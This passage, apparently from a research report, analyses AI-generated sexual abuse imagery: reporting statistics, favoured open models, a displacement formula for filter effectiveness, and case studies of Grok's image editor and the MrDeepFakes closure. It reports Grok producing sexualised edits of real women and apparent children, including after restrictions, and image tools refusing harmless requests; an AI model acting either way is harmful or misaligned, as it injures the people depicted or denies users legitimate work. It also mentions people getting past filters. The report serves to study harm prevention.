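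Training data therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 total. The two categories that clearly involve people making, trying to make or possessing AI-generated CSAM come to about 37,000 reports, or 2.5%. The category of 145,000 is harder to interpret because NCMEC describes it in two ways. Its page on generative AI says these people used AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, while *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says they altered or manipulated it. Someone who uploads an old abuse photograph to a chatbot and asks nothing might fit the first description but not the second.

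Without Amazon's reports, the total still rose five- or sixfold, from 67,000 in 2024 to between 330,000 and 400,000. The результат depends on whether one adds up the smaller categories or subtracts Amazon's rounded figure from the rounded total. The comparison may not be fair, because Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024 and some of the 67,000 reports may have come from it.

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025. For about six months, news coverage mistakenly treated the whole number as a flood of AI-generated CSAM, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.

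Companies can report only what they see, so CyberTipline data overrepresents hosted services, the opposite of the bias in the forums. A hosted service that scans uploads may file thousands of reports, while no company sees what someone makes with a private copy of Stable Diffusion. A company that checks carefully also looks worse than one that never checks, because it files more reports. Companies' labels for AI-generated files are unreliable too. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, but the reporting companies had marked only about 11,000.

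Still, the 30,000 attempts show that many people try to make CSAM where a company can see them, despite the advice on the forums. The figure counts reports rather than people and doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, but it is a good reason not to assume that everyone who seeks this material is a cautious expert with a private model.

### Search hits for open video models

For video, Kamachee and colleagues compared the ten open-weight model families described earlier. They searched for each model's name in three general and three sexual Reddit communities. They also ran each search on Civitai and an archive of its models, with the filter for sexual content on and then off, and calculated the difference between the two counts. Finally, they counted videos on Civitai by model.

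In each cell below, the first number is the model's share of non-sexual results and the second its share of sexual results.

| Model family | Reddit search hits | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11% / 0.5% | 3% / 6% | 6% / 1% |

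Kamachee and colleagues name all four as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is consistent only for Wan, whose share of sexual results is larger than its share of other results in every column. LTX-Video's share of sexual results is more than double its share of other results on the model sites, but on Reddit it is a tiny fraction. Even Wan's figures vary a lot between sites, and Stable Video Diffusion ranks above it on Reddit.

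Search hits are also a loose measure of use, since a post complaining about a model counts as much as a video made with it. All ten families are open-weight, so Wan's 62% is a share among open models and can't show how they compare with hosted ones. The researchers also searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, which is hosted, and it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in that sample. They collected those results in November 2025, before the wave of non-consensual images made with Grok.

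The study's bigger weakness is that it uses sexual content as a stand-in for abuse. A video of an invented woman counts as sexual content but has no victim. People who make such videos don't need a model that can copy a real person's face, so they may prefer different models from people who make abusive videos.

### Fakes of real people on a request board

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, avoided most of this problem by studying a board on a large anonymous forum where people ask for sexual fakes of real people. They collected 3,661 threads from 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 fakes, about a third of them videos. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one.

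The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, close to its 62% share in the earlier search. The two studies used different methods on different sites, so their agreement suggests that Wan is the most used video model among people who make this material. For images, the detector attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, and 15.3% to Flux.

The image figures leave out 2,363 photographs in which someone had replaced only the clothes, because detectors often classify such pictures as real and can't reliably identify the model that made them. This is exactly the kind of picture that nudify apps and image-editing services make. The board also attracts people who have not managed to make a fake themselves, since someone who got what he wanted from an app has no reason to post a request.

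Knowing which model made an image doesn't show where the model ran. An SDXL image may come from a home computer or from a nudify app that runs SDXL. ChatGPT's filters would affect neither, but closing the app would stop the second. The share of abuse made with open-weight models is therefore larger than the share made by people running models themselves, perhaps much larger.

About 56% of the fakes showed people the researchers' classifier did not recognise as celebrities, a group that included influencers with more than 10,000 followers. Cui and colleagues call this a shift from the 4.7% found in earlier work. Some of the difference must come from the choice of site, because earlier researchers studied a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The classifier was also wrong about 12 of its 100 test images. But requests for fakes of private people outnumbered requests for celebrities by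 nearly three to one, and errors of that size would not easily explain such a wide gap.

The choice of tool depended partly on the target. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of images of celebrities but only 18.2% of images of other people, probably because many ready-made adapters reproduce celebrities' likenesses. For video, which can be made from a single photograph, Wan was the most common tool for both groups.

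Most people on the board who wanted a fake posted a photograph and waited for one of a small number of skilled members to make it. The most prolific of these members posted 780 items. Some opened threads with a list of the effects they offered and rules for ordering. Requesters need no model, app or money, but they have to show their target's photograph to strangers and may never get an answer.

### How people learn, and why they do it

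Skilled and unskilled people also gather in different places. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compared 282,154 comments from a technical community on an anonymous forum with 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. Members of the technical community shared 156 adapters that reproduced the likenesses of 141 female celebrities, while Reddit users linked to 54 commercial nudify apps. The model that forum members mentioned most for making fake nudes came up 1,049 times on the forum and 18 times on Reddit.

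Many of the Reddit links were advertisements, so they are better evidence of where app makers look for customers than of which tools people use. On the technical forum, Medeiros and colleagues linked members who taught others to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making fakes, but this doesn't prove that the teaching caused newcomers to start. Tracking a newcomer also requires a lasting username, and named users wrote only about 4% of the comments. Still, if a few teachers bring in many of the new producers, moderators could do more by removing those teachers than by removing pictures one at a time.

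*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports on interviews with 28 adults who make sexual content with AI, most of them from a community that bans non-consensual imagery. The participants were unusually committed, and some spent hours a day on it. Of the 22 who made images, 16 had assembled their own set of models, adapters and other programs. Nine of the 16 ran the models on their own computers and eight used remote ones, including one person who did both. The other six image makers used ready-made services.

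The participants' motives were mostly not abusive. They wanted artistic freedom, a technical challenge, money, company, or pictures that suited unusual sexual interests. Some had joined communities that made sexual content because of a filter. One participant went looking for these communities after ChatGPT's refusals annoyed them while they were writing stories and poetry. Another participant wanted to train a model on a character and found that the most skilled teachers were in those communities.

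The participants who wrote sexual text behaved differently. Of these 17 people, 12 ended up using general-purpose services in ways the services' owners didn't intend, and two of those 12 had tried a local model before going back to a hosted one. The likely reason is that hosted language models were enough better to matter to them, whereas open image models were already good enough. Some people therefore put up with a filter, or find a way past it, to get a better result instead of moving to an unfiltered tool.

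Three participants disclosed that they had made non-consensual intimate imagery, although one later retracted this. Their general working methods differed. One misused mainstream services, another combined a specialised service with models on a remote computer, and the third ran models at home and sold commissions. Across the interviews, participants gave sexual gratification, boredom, status and payment as motives, and some insisted that they did no harm. Three people are too few to show how common each method is, and other participants may not have disclosed making such images. A filter on mainstream services would have affected one of the three but probably not another.

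### Teenagers and other casual users

Teenagers who make fakes of classmates rarely appear in studies of specialist forums. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* describes a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, of whom 2% admitted making deepfake nudes. Most of them said they learned about the tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

Two percent of 1,200 is about 24 people, which is too few to rank those sources. Others may have made such images but not wanted to admit it. One in 17 of the teenagers said someone had made such an image of them. This share can be higher than 2% because one person can target several classmates and some of the makers are adults.

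Victims' reports provide evidence even when nobody has found the file or identified the tool. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* covers a service that lets children in the UK report sexual images of themselves. In 2025, 397 reports included imagery that the child believed was fake, and 420 did in the first half of 2026. The service only began letting children mark imagery as fake in 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the option. Children may also be unable to tell an AI image from one made with ordinary editing software.

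NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. These offenders may have little in common with the forum members who trade adapted models. A chatbot's refusal or an app's removal from a store might stop a teenager who acts on impulse, but it would make little difference to someone who already has the models on his computer.

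Each group's share of the abuse depends on whether one counts pictures or victims. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each make two fakes of a different classmate, while three forum members each post 780 items, as the most prolific member did. The teenagers make 2,000 pictures and the forum members 2,340. A measure that stopped every teenager would prevent less than half of the pictures but would spare 1,000 children.

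## How to estimate the harm a restriction prevents

The harm a restriction prevents is the difference between the harm that would occur without it and the harm that occurs with it, including harm done with other tools. For example, a teenager refused by one tool may use another that evening, in which case the refusal has prevented no harm.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what would occur with the alternatives already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, and work through them for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII):

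1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and coordinated groups make sexual pictures of people they know and of public figures.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called StopNCII coordinates removals across several of them.
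4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People can fine-tune an open model on a particular person. Once someone shares the result, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Acting against models tailored for NCII is.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

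Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that defending against it seems hard. Using the same steps, they rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, so the method doesn't always lead to a high risk estimate for open models.

Researchers checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse to see which of six steps of analysis it covered. Only the study of AI-generated CSAM, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, covered all six. It found that photorealistic computer-generated material made up less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums it examined, and that most of this material came from Stable Diffusion models. It also described harms that an image count would miss, such as the extra work for police trying to identify real children among generated ones. Even this study, which covered all six steps, did not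 put a number on the added harm. The NCII study never compared open models with Photoshop or hosted services, and the voice cloning study made little direct comparison of that kind.

Such comparisons are still rare. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations fail to measure models systematically against existing tools.

The result also depends on which alternatives count as "already available". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the riskiest one already released, total risk can become unacceptable even though every model looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing harm by 5%, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but total harm rises by 63%.

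*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six large AI companies refer to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These frameworks mainly concern catastrophes rather than fake nudes, but a company could defend a permissive image generator in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that this reasoning can lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

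### A formula for displacement

Displacement is the movement of blocked users to another tool, site or method. A simple estimate of what a restriction achieves is

harm prevented = N × h × b × (1 − m × s × r)

added up over groups of users. N is the number of attempts that would otherwise succeed, h the harm each would do, and b the share that the restriction blocks. Of the people it blocks, a share m move elsewhere, and a share s of those succeed there. The severity r compares the harm they then do with the harm they would have done with the first tool.

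In this example with invented numbers, casual users make 9,000 attempts and determined users make 1,000. A filter blocks 90% of both. Of those blocked, 5% of the casual users and 80% of the determined users move to an open model, where they all succeed and do the same harm as before (s and r are both 1).

- Casual users: the filter blocks 8,100 attempts, 405 of them succeed elsewhere, and 7,695 never succeed.
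- Determined users: the filter blocks 900 attempts, 720 succeed elsewhere, and 180 never succeed.

The filter therefore prevents 7,875 of the 10,000 attempts, or 79%. But suppose a determined attempt does 20 times as much harm as a casual one, because the person makes more pictures or spreads them more widely. If a casual attempt does one unit of harm, the total is 9,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 29,000 units. The filter prevents 7,695 + 20 × 180 = 11,295 of them, or 39%.

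Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Harm prevented if all attempts do equal harm | Harm prevented if determined attempts do 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 39% |
| The filter blocks 99%, not 90% | 87% | 43% |
| Half of blocked casual users move, not 5% | 42% | 26% |
| All blocked determined users move, not 80% | 77% | 27% |
| Half of blocked determined users move, not 80% | 81% | 58% |
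| Only half of those who move succeed | 84% | 64% |
| Those who move do 1.5 times as much harm as before | 73% | 13% |

Filter accuracy is the only quantity that companies measure carefully, but improving it changes the result in the right-hand column least. That result depends most on how determined users fare after the filter blocks them, which almost nobody measures. If harm is equal, the most important unknown is how many casual users give up.

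The last row also shows how a restriction can increase harm. If 80% of a group move and then do more than 1.25 times as much harm as they did before, the group's total harm rises. This could happen if people who would have made one picture with a chatbot join a forum, learn to run a private model and make hundreds.

An "attempt" here has to mean one person's whole effort to get a picture, not a single prompt. Because people can keep trying, b is lower than the percentage of prompts blocked in a company's test, unless the company also suspends accounts.

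The share who move also depends on how much time has passed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that people without access find a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance of having found one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A determined user who would take a month on average has about a 21% chance of finding one within a week and an almost 100% chance within a year. A casual user who would take ten years on average has only about a 10% chance within a year. People also stop looking, so for someone acting on a passing grudge, a week's delay may work as well as a permanent block. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, develop this idea more fully by comparing the time a safeguard adds with the time people are willing to spend.

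### The argument from available alternatives

If everyone can get the same picture elsewhere for free within hours, then m × s × r is close to 1 and even a perfect filter prevents almost nothing. Much of the evidence fits this argument. None of the open models tested for *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, showed any sign of a working safety filter. Nobody can recall downloaded models, and nudify apps let people without technical skill use them. The people who do the most harm have the most reason to switch to unfiltered tools, while the filter still blocks lawful users.

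Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar take a similar view of safety training in chatbots in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. Commey adds that if an adversary already has a substitute, withholding a model leaves that adversary just as capable and deprives defenders of a useful tool. By defenders he mostly means people who protect software, and a model that finds security flaws also helps them fix those flaws. His point about defenders hardly applies to NCII, because a model that undresses people does almost nothing to protect the women in the photographs. Open image models do have other benefits, for art, research and privacy.

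Kamachee and colleagues call the claim that safeguards are pointless the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that extra effort deters casual users, that the first widely available tools set norms for later ones, and that the law can target people who deliberately get around a safeguard.

The point about effort is the most convincing, and part of the evidence for it comes from studies of online piracy. Abuse on X also suggests that convenience matters. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) identified about 1,500 public conversations in which someone explicitly asked Grok for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied, about 3% of the image conversations the researchers could analyse. Nudify apps already existed, but these people used the tool built into X, in public. Some of them would presumably have gone to an app if Grok had refused, but the study can't show how many.

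But a refusal adds only the effort of using the next easiest tool. That effort was hours of work when the only alternative was running a private model. Now it may be a web search, so the 5% in the example could easily be too low for people who want a fake nude.

The claim about norms is harder to test. Kamachee and colleagues point out that people still use models trained on the original LAION-5B dataset, even though its makers modified it in August 2024 to deal with the CSAM in it. This is good evidence that an early technical choice can have effects for years. It is much weaker evidence that strict filters on ChatGPT change how users or other developers think about fake nudes. Refusals can also push people toward uncensored communities, which one writer sought out because ChatGPT kept refusing harmless stories.

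Someone who disables a safety checker and installs an adapter made for nudes will struggle to claim in court that it was an accident. Uploading a photograph to a nudify app doesn't provide the same evidence of intent, because the app never had a filter to bypass. Police also have to find the offender, and if he used a private copy of a model, no company has a record of what he did. Evidence of bypassing a filter is therefore most useful against people who make and share modified models, since they publish it themselves.

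Williams and colleagues offer another reply, which doesn't depend on anyone giving up. If risk grows with the number of people who use unsafe tools, a company that drops its safeguards because a competitor has none increases the total risk. A button for making fake nudes in an app with hundreds of millions of users would tempt many people who had never thought of looking for one, which would raise N in the formula. So even when open models exist, a filter on a popular service prevents attempts that nobody would have made with an obscure tool.

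These replies show that filters on one tool are not pointless, but the filters may still do little against determined people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### What restrictions cost

Restrictions also block people who mean no harm. DALL·E 3 produced only 33.5% of the requested pictures in the "People" category of *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well image generators depict different cultures. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also ran with a filter, produced 98.8%. DALL·E 3 produced more than 94% in the food, fashion, celebrations and architecture categories, so its filters mostly blocked pictures of people. DALL·E 3 is an old model, but newer ones also refuse harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive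 stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

One refusal can lead to others. *The Violation State* (2026) reports that a chatbot refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests made after an earlier request in the same conversation had broken its rules, including all 30 requests for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 such requests in conversations without a violation. A user could probably fix this by starting a new conversation, but would first have to guess the cause.

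When people blocked by a filter succeed elsewhere, the service refuses more harmless requests for each harm it prevents. In the earlier illustration of a filter set to its middle threshold, the service refused about a million harmless requests to catch 9,800 forbidden ones, or about 102 for each one caught. If 5% of the people it catches succeed elsewhere, the ratio rises to about 107 harmless refusals for each harm prevented. If 80% do, it rises to about 510. That many small annoyances may still be justified to spare someone a fake nude, but they are too many for stopping a misleading cartoon.

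A restriction may also push people to other tools where nobody reports them and their victims have nowhere to complain. This doesn't justify allowing abuse in order to monitor it, since a service that refuses a request for CSAM can still report the person who made it. But the service learns nothing about people who stay away because they expect to be caught.

### Classmates, organised offenders and fraudsters

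In a school, most offenders are probably casual, so refusals and delays can prevent a lot of harm. But a boy may find a nudify app after ChatGPT refuses him. Suppose 60% of blocked teenagers look for an app and all of them find one that works. ChatGPT's filter then prevents 40% of the fakes it refuses to make. If app stores and search engines make half of those searches fail, the same filter prevents 70%. A restriction on one tool prevents more harm when the next easiest tool is also hard to get, so the effects of the two measures should be estimated together.

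A filter on a hosted service prevents much less harm from organised CSAM production, because offenders who already run private models rarely try to produce it there. The harm they cause is also severe and they have others to teach them, which puts them at the worst end of the table. Action against the people who adapt and share the models, and police work on the forums, should matter more.

Hosted services should still refuse every such request, since less cautious offenders try to use them. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, but it makes an exception for AI-generated CSAM because the content is harmful however it is used. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also warn that loosely moderated services make it easier to produce such material without modifying a model.

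A professional voice fraudster can set up a private model once and use it for thousands of calls, while a teenager who wants a single picture has to do the same work for just that one. Open speech models already copy voices well, so for the professional, m, s and r may all be close to 1. A consent check on one cloning service therefore mainly stops amateurs.

Fraudsters can also use human impostors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 calls with a cloned voice deceive 20 families and 1,000 calls from an impostor deceive 10. Even if every cloning tool disappeared, fraudsters could still deceive half as many families with the same number of calls. Delaying suspicious transfers and calling back to verify the caller work against both kinds of fraud.

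## What happened when access was opened or closed

Nobody has blocked a random half of an image tool's users and tracked what they did next, so researchers have to rely on sudden changes in access that somebody happened to measure. X gave its users a one-click image editor in December 2025 and partly withdrew it in January 2026. Earlier in 2025, a leading site for sexual deepfakes closed, and Civitai tightened its rules and banned models of real people.

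### Grok's image editor on X

By late December 2025, people had been able to download capable image models for more than three years. Elon Musk then announced that X users could edit any picture posted there with one click, using Grok, from his company xAI. Use of the editor surged on 29 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from that date, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

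Its researchers drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok made in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. To find sexualised images of children, software picked out candidates and people checked them. This left 101 images, which scales up to about 23,000. Chance alone would shift the 3 million by only about 1%, or 30,000, either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

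The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. The researchers counted photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, and they saw neither the prompts nor the original photographs. Their total therefore includes any pictures that women edited of themselves, any holiday photos that already showed a bikini, and any images of people Grok invented, so it is not a count of NCII.

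AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. About 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to someone else's post, which suggests that many users were editing other people's photographs. Grok complied with plain requests, so users didn't need any tricks.

Other counts measured different things. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Verge Today's *In nine days, Grok shared 1.8 million sexualized images of women* (2026) cited a New York Times estimate, and Indicator cited one from Copyleaks, an AI-detection company. The table converts all four to hourly rates.

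| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised images, including swimwear | 11,400 |
| New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | 60 |

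Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covers only the images the company observed, not all of X. The other three figures are of the same order of magnitude. Even if nine in ten of the 3 million images were harmless, or replaced fakes that people would have made with another tool, about 300,000 would remain.

### Convenience and reach

For comparison, Oh looked at the other leading websites for undressing images, of which there were five, according to Bloomberg. TechSpot reports that together they averaged 79 new images an hour, so Grok was producing about 85 times as many. Even if 79 were the average for each site, Grok would have produced about 17 times as many as all five combined.

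That comparison probably leaves out most of what nudify apps make, because an app can send its pictures only to the customer. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, that 34 undressing services had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. If one visitor in five made a single picture that month, those services would have produced about 6,700 an hour, as many as Grok did on the day Oh measured it. Her comparison is therefore better evidence of how many fakes Grok published than of the total number made.

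Before Grok, someone who wanted to post a sexual fake had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* points out that X combined these four steps into one. The tool and the photograph were already on the site, and Grok posted the generated picture as a reply, often beneath the post of the woman pictured. People scrolling past could see both the request and the result, which probably taught some of them to try it.

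This is strong evidence that convenience matters. Open models and nudify apps were available throughout 2025, but X did not fill with sexualised edits until the site had a built-in editor. In the displacement formula, the feature seems to have greatly increased the number of attempts. But nobody reported whether visits to nudify apps fell during those 11 days, so the number of additional fakes is unknown.

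The harm a picture does also depends on how many people see it. A fake posted under a woman's own photograph can be seen by her, her friends and her employer within minutes. If X refuses a user's request and he makes the same picture with a private app, she suffers less if he keeps it to himself, but he may still send it to people she knows.

### The restrictions of January 2026

X and two governments restricted Grok in stages.

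| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images with Grok on X | The separate Grok app, which was still free |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok | Access from other countries |
| 14 January | X announced a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothing through the @Grok account | Grok's own website and app |
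| 14 January | X said it would stop users generating real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal, including the UK | Places where it is legal, and Grok's own website and app |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the first restriction, and TechSpot (2026) describes the two restrictions that X announced on 14 January.

According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall probably doesn't explain most of that fall. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all afterwards. If they had wanted the same mix of images as other users, the paywall would have reduced the number of images but not the share showing people in minimal clothing.

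The paywall alone could explain the change only if that share had been below 10% among verified users all along and about 65% among the rest. A gap that wide is unlikely. X had probably tightened its filters a little before it announced the new rules, though some users may also have lost interest or become more careful.

The number of images showing people in minimal clothing can also fall by more than their share does. If the paywall halved the total number of images while that share dropped from 53% to 10%, the number of such images fell by about 90%. The share dropped within two weeks, while every open model, nudify app and private copy was still available.

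The 3% figure in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* comes from conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after all these restrictions, so Grok was still complying with some requests to sexualise real people. The daily share varied, with one peak slightly above 6%, but the abuse never stopped. The 3% can't be compared with the earlier 53% to measure progress, because the later study counted explicit requests that Grok obeyed, while the earlier one counted any picture of someone in minimal clothing. The later study also has no figures from before January.

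Its breakdown of requests suggests how people got results despite the new rule. About 60% of the successful requests asked for clothing to be made more revealing, and 42% asked for clothing to be removed or for more nudity. Only 5% asked for a bikini or other swimwear, the kind of edit that had attracted the most publicity. X may have blocked the best-known request more reliably than its variations, or users may have switched to other requests.

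A few users made many of the remaining images. The study linked 1,526 cases to 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each. Since X had limited the feature to paying subscribers, it presumably had payment records for these accounts. Closing those nine accounts could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample, depending on how easily their owners could open new ones.

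### What remained on Grok's own site

The restrictions were mainly on X, and xAI ran the same tool elsewhere. AI Forensics found in January that people could get far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts, from Grok's website and app than from the @Grok account. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, Reuters reporters found in February that Grok had stopped publicly posting large numbers of sexualised images on X, but that the chatbot still made them when asked. It did so even after the reporters told it that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated.

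When WIRED looked again in June, it found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

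Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported that users could still make new images after the restrictions. A picture that was still online in June may predate the restrictions, in which case it shows a failure to remove old material. WIRED found dozens of examples, but without a rate, these can't show whether abuse on Grok's website had risen or fallen since January.

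The biggest gap in the evidence is how many people moved from X to that website. Moving would have required no new model, no technical skill and perhaps no new account. If most of the people making fakes on X did move, the January restrictions mainly made the abuse less visible. The restrictions would still have spared some women from finding a fake beneath their own posts, but they would have prevented much less abuse than the fall on X suggests.

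### The closure of MrDeepFakes

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MrDeepFakes as the most prominent marketplace for sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. A week later MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the Act prompted the provider's decision.

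In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was a request board on the large anonymous forum that Cui and colleagues also examined. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the other two Website A, which has 2.7 million registered users, and Website B, a picture-sharing site that has run since at least 2006.

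A simple comparison of posts before and after the closure would be misleading, because a forum can grow or shrink for many reasons. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control, an estimate of how much deepfake activity each forum would have had without the law and the closure. They made it from the forum's other pornographic sections, such as those for amateur photographs or particular fetishes. If Y is the number of deepfake posts in a given week and X₁ to Xₙ are the numbers in the other sections, the effect for that week is

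Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

The method chooses weights w that add up to 1 and make the mix follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. Suppose a mix of 60% of one section and 40% of another matched the deepfake section until then. If that mix predicts 1,000 posts for a week in June and the deepfake section has 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts that week.

The researchers tested whether such a gap could arise by chance by repeating the calculation for each of the other 26 sections, as if the law and closure had targeted that section. If the deepfake section departs from its prediction more sharply than all the others, the p-value is 1 in 27, or about 0.037.

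| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the prediction | Rank among all sections tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
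| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The increases were large on two of the forums. Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study, so 737 extra posts is nearly half the average. The extra posts came to about a third of the average on the request board and about a ninth in Website B's AI-generated section.

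Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity stayed at or above the expected level on every site. Celebrity posts on Website B did fall below that level, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Users there choose their own tags, so some may have kept posting celebrity fakes but stopped tagging them "celebrities".

The result for the request board is the largest but also the weakest statistically. With only ten boards to compare, the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. An incident had also taken the whole forum offline from 14 to 25 April, so users were still returning when the post-vote period began.

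The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened threads on the board and classified 86% as requests for AI sexual fakes of real people. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and the people asking often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

### Whether the gains match the loss

Users moving from MrDeepFakes probably don't account for all the posts that other sites gained after it closed. MrDeepFakes had collected 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over seven years, an average of about 134 posts a week. The deepfake section of Website A and the AI-generated section of Website B together gained 840 posts a week, more than six times that average.

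The number of contributors supports the same conclusion. Website A gained about 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or more than 2,500 in total, while fewer than 2,000 people had ever posted to MrDeepFakes. The 2,500 may include some people twice, because anyone who returned after two months away counted as newly active. Even so, former members of MrDeepFakes can't account for all the growth unless they posted far more on their new sites than on the old one.

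Better tools were probably also increasing the number of deepfakes. Open video generators such as Wan, for example, became available in 2025 and made it easier to produce sexual videos from a photograph. A synthetic control made from ordinary pornography would not account for this, because better generators have little effect on activity in a section of amateur photographs. The resulting growth in deepfakes would appear in the table as an effect of the law and the closure.

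The timing on Website A supports this doubt. Activity there began to rise above the predicted level in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven before the closure, so the closure cannot have started the rise. The researchers repeated their analysis with a starting date of 16 March, the date of a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gain hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the break from the earlier pattern became much sharper. They suggest that users may have anticipated stricter rules, which is possible.

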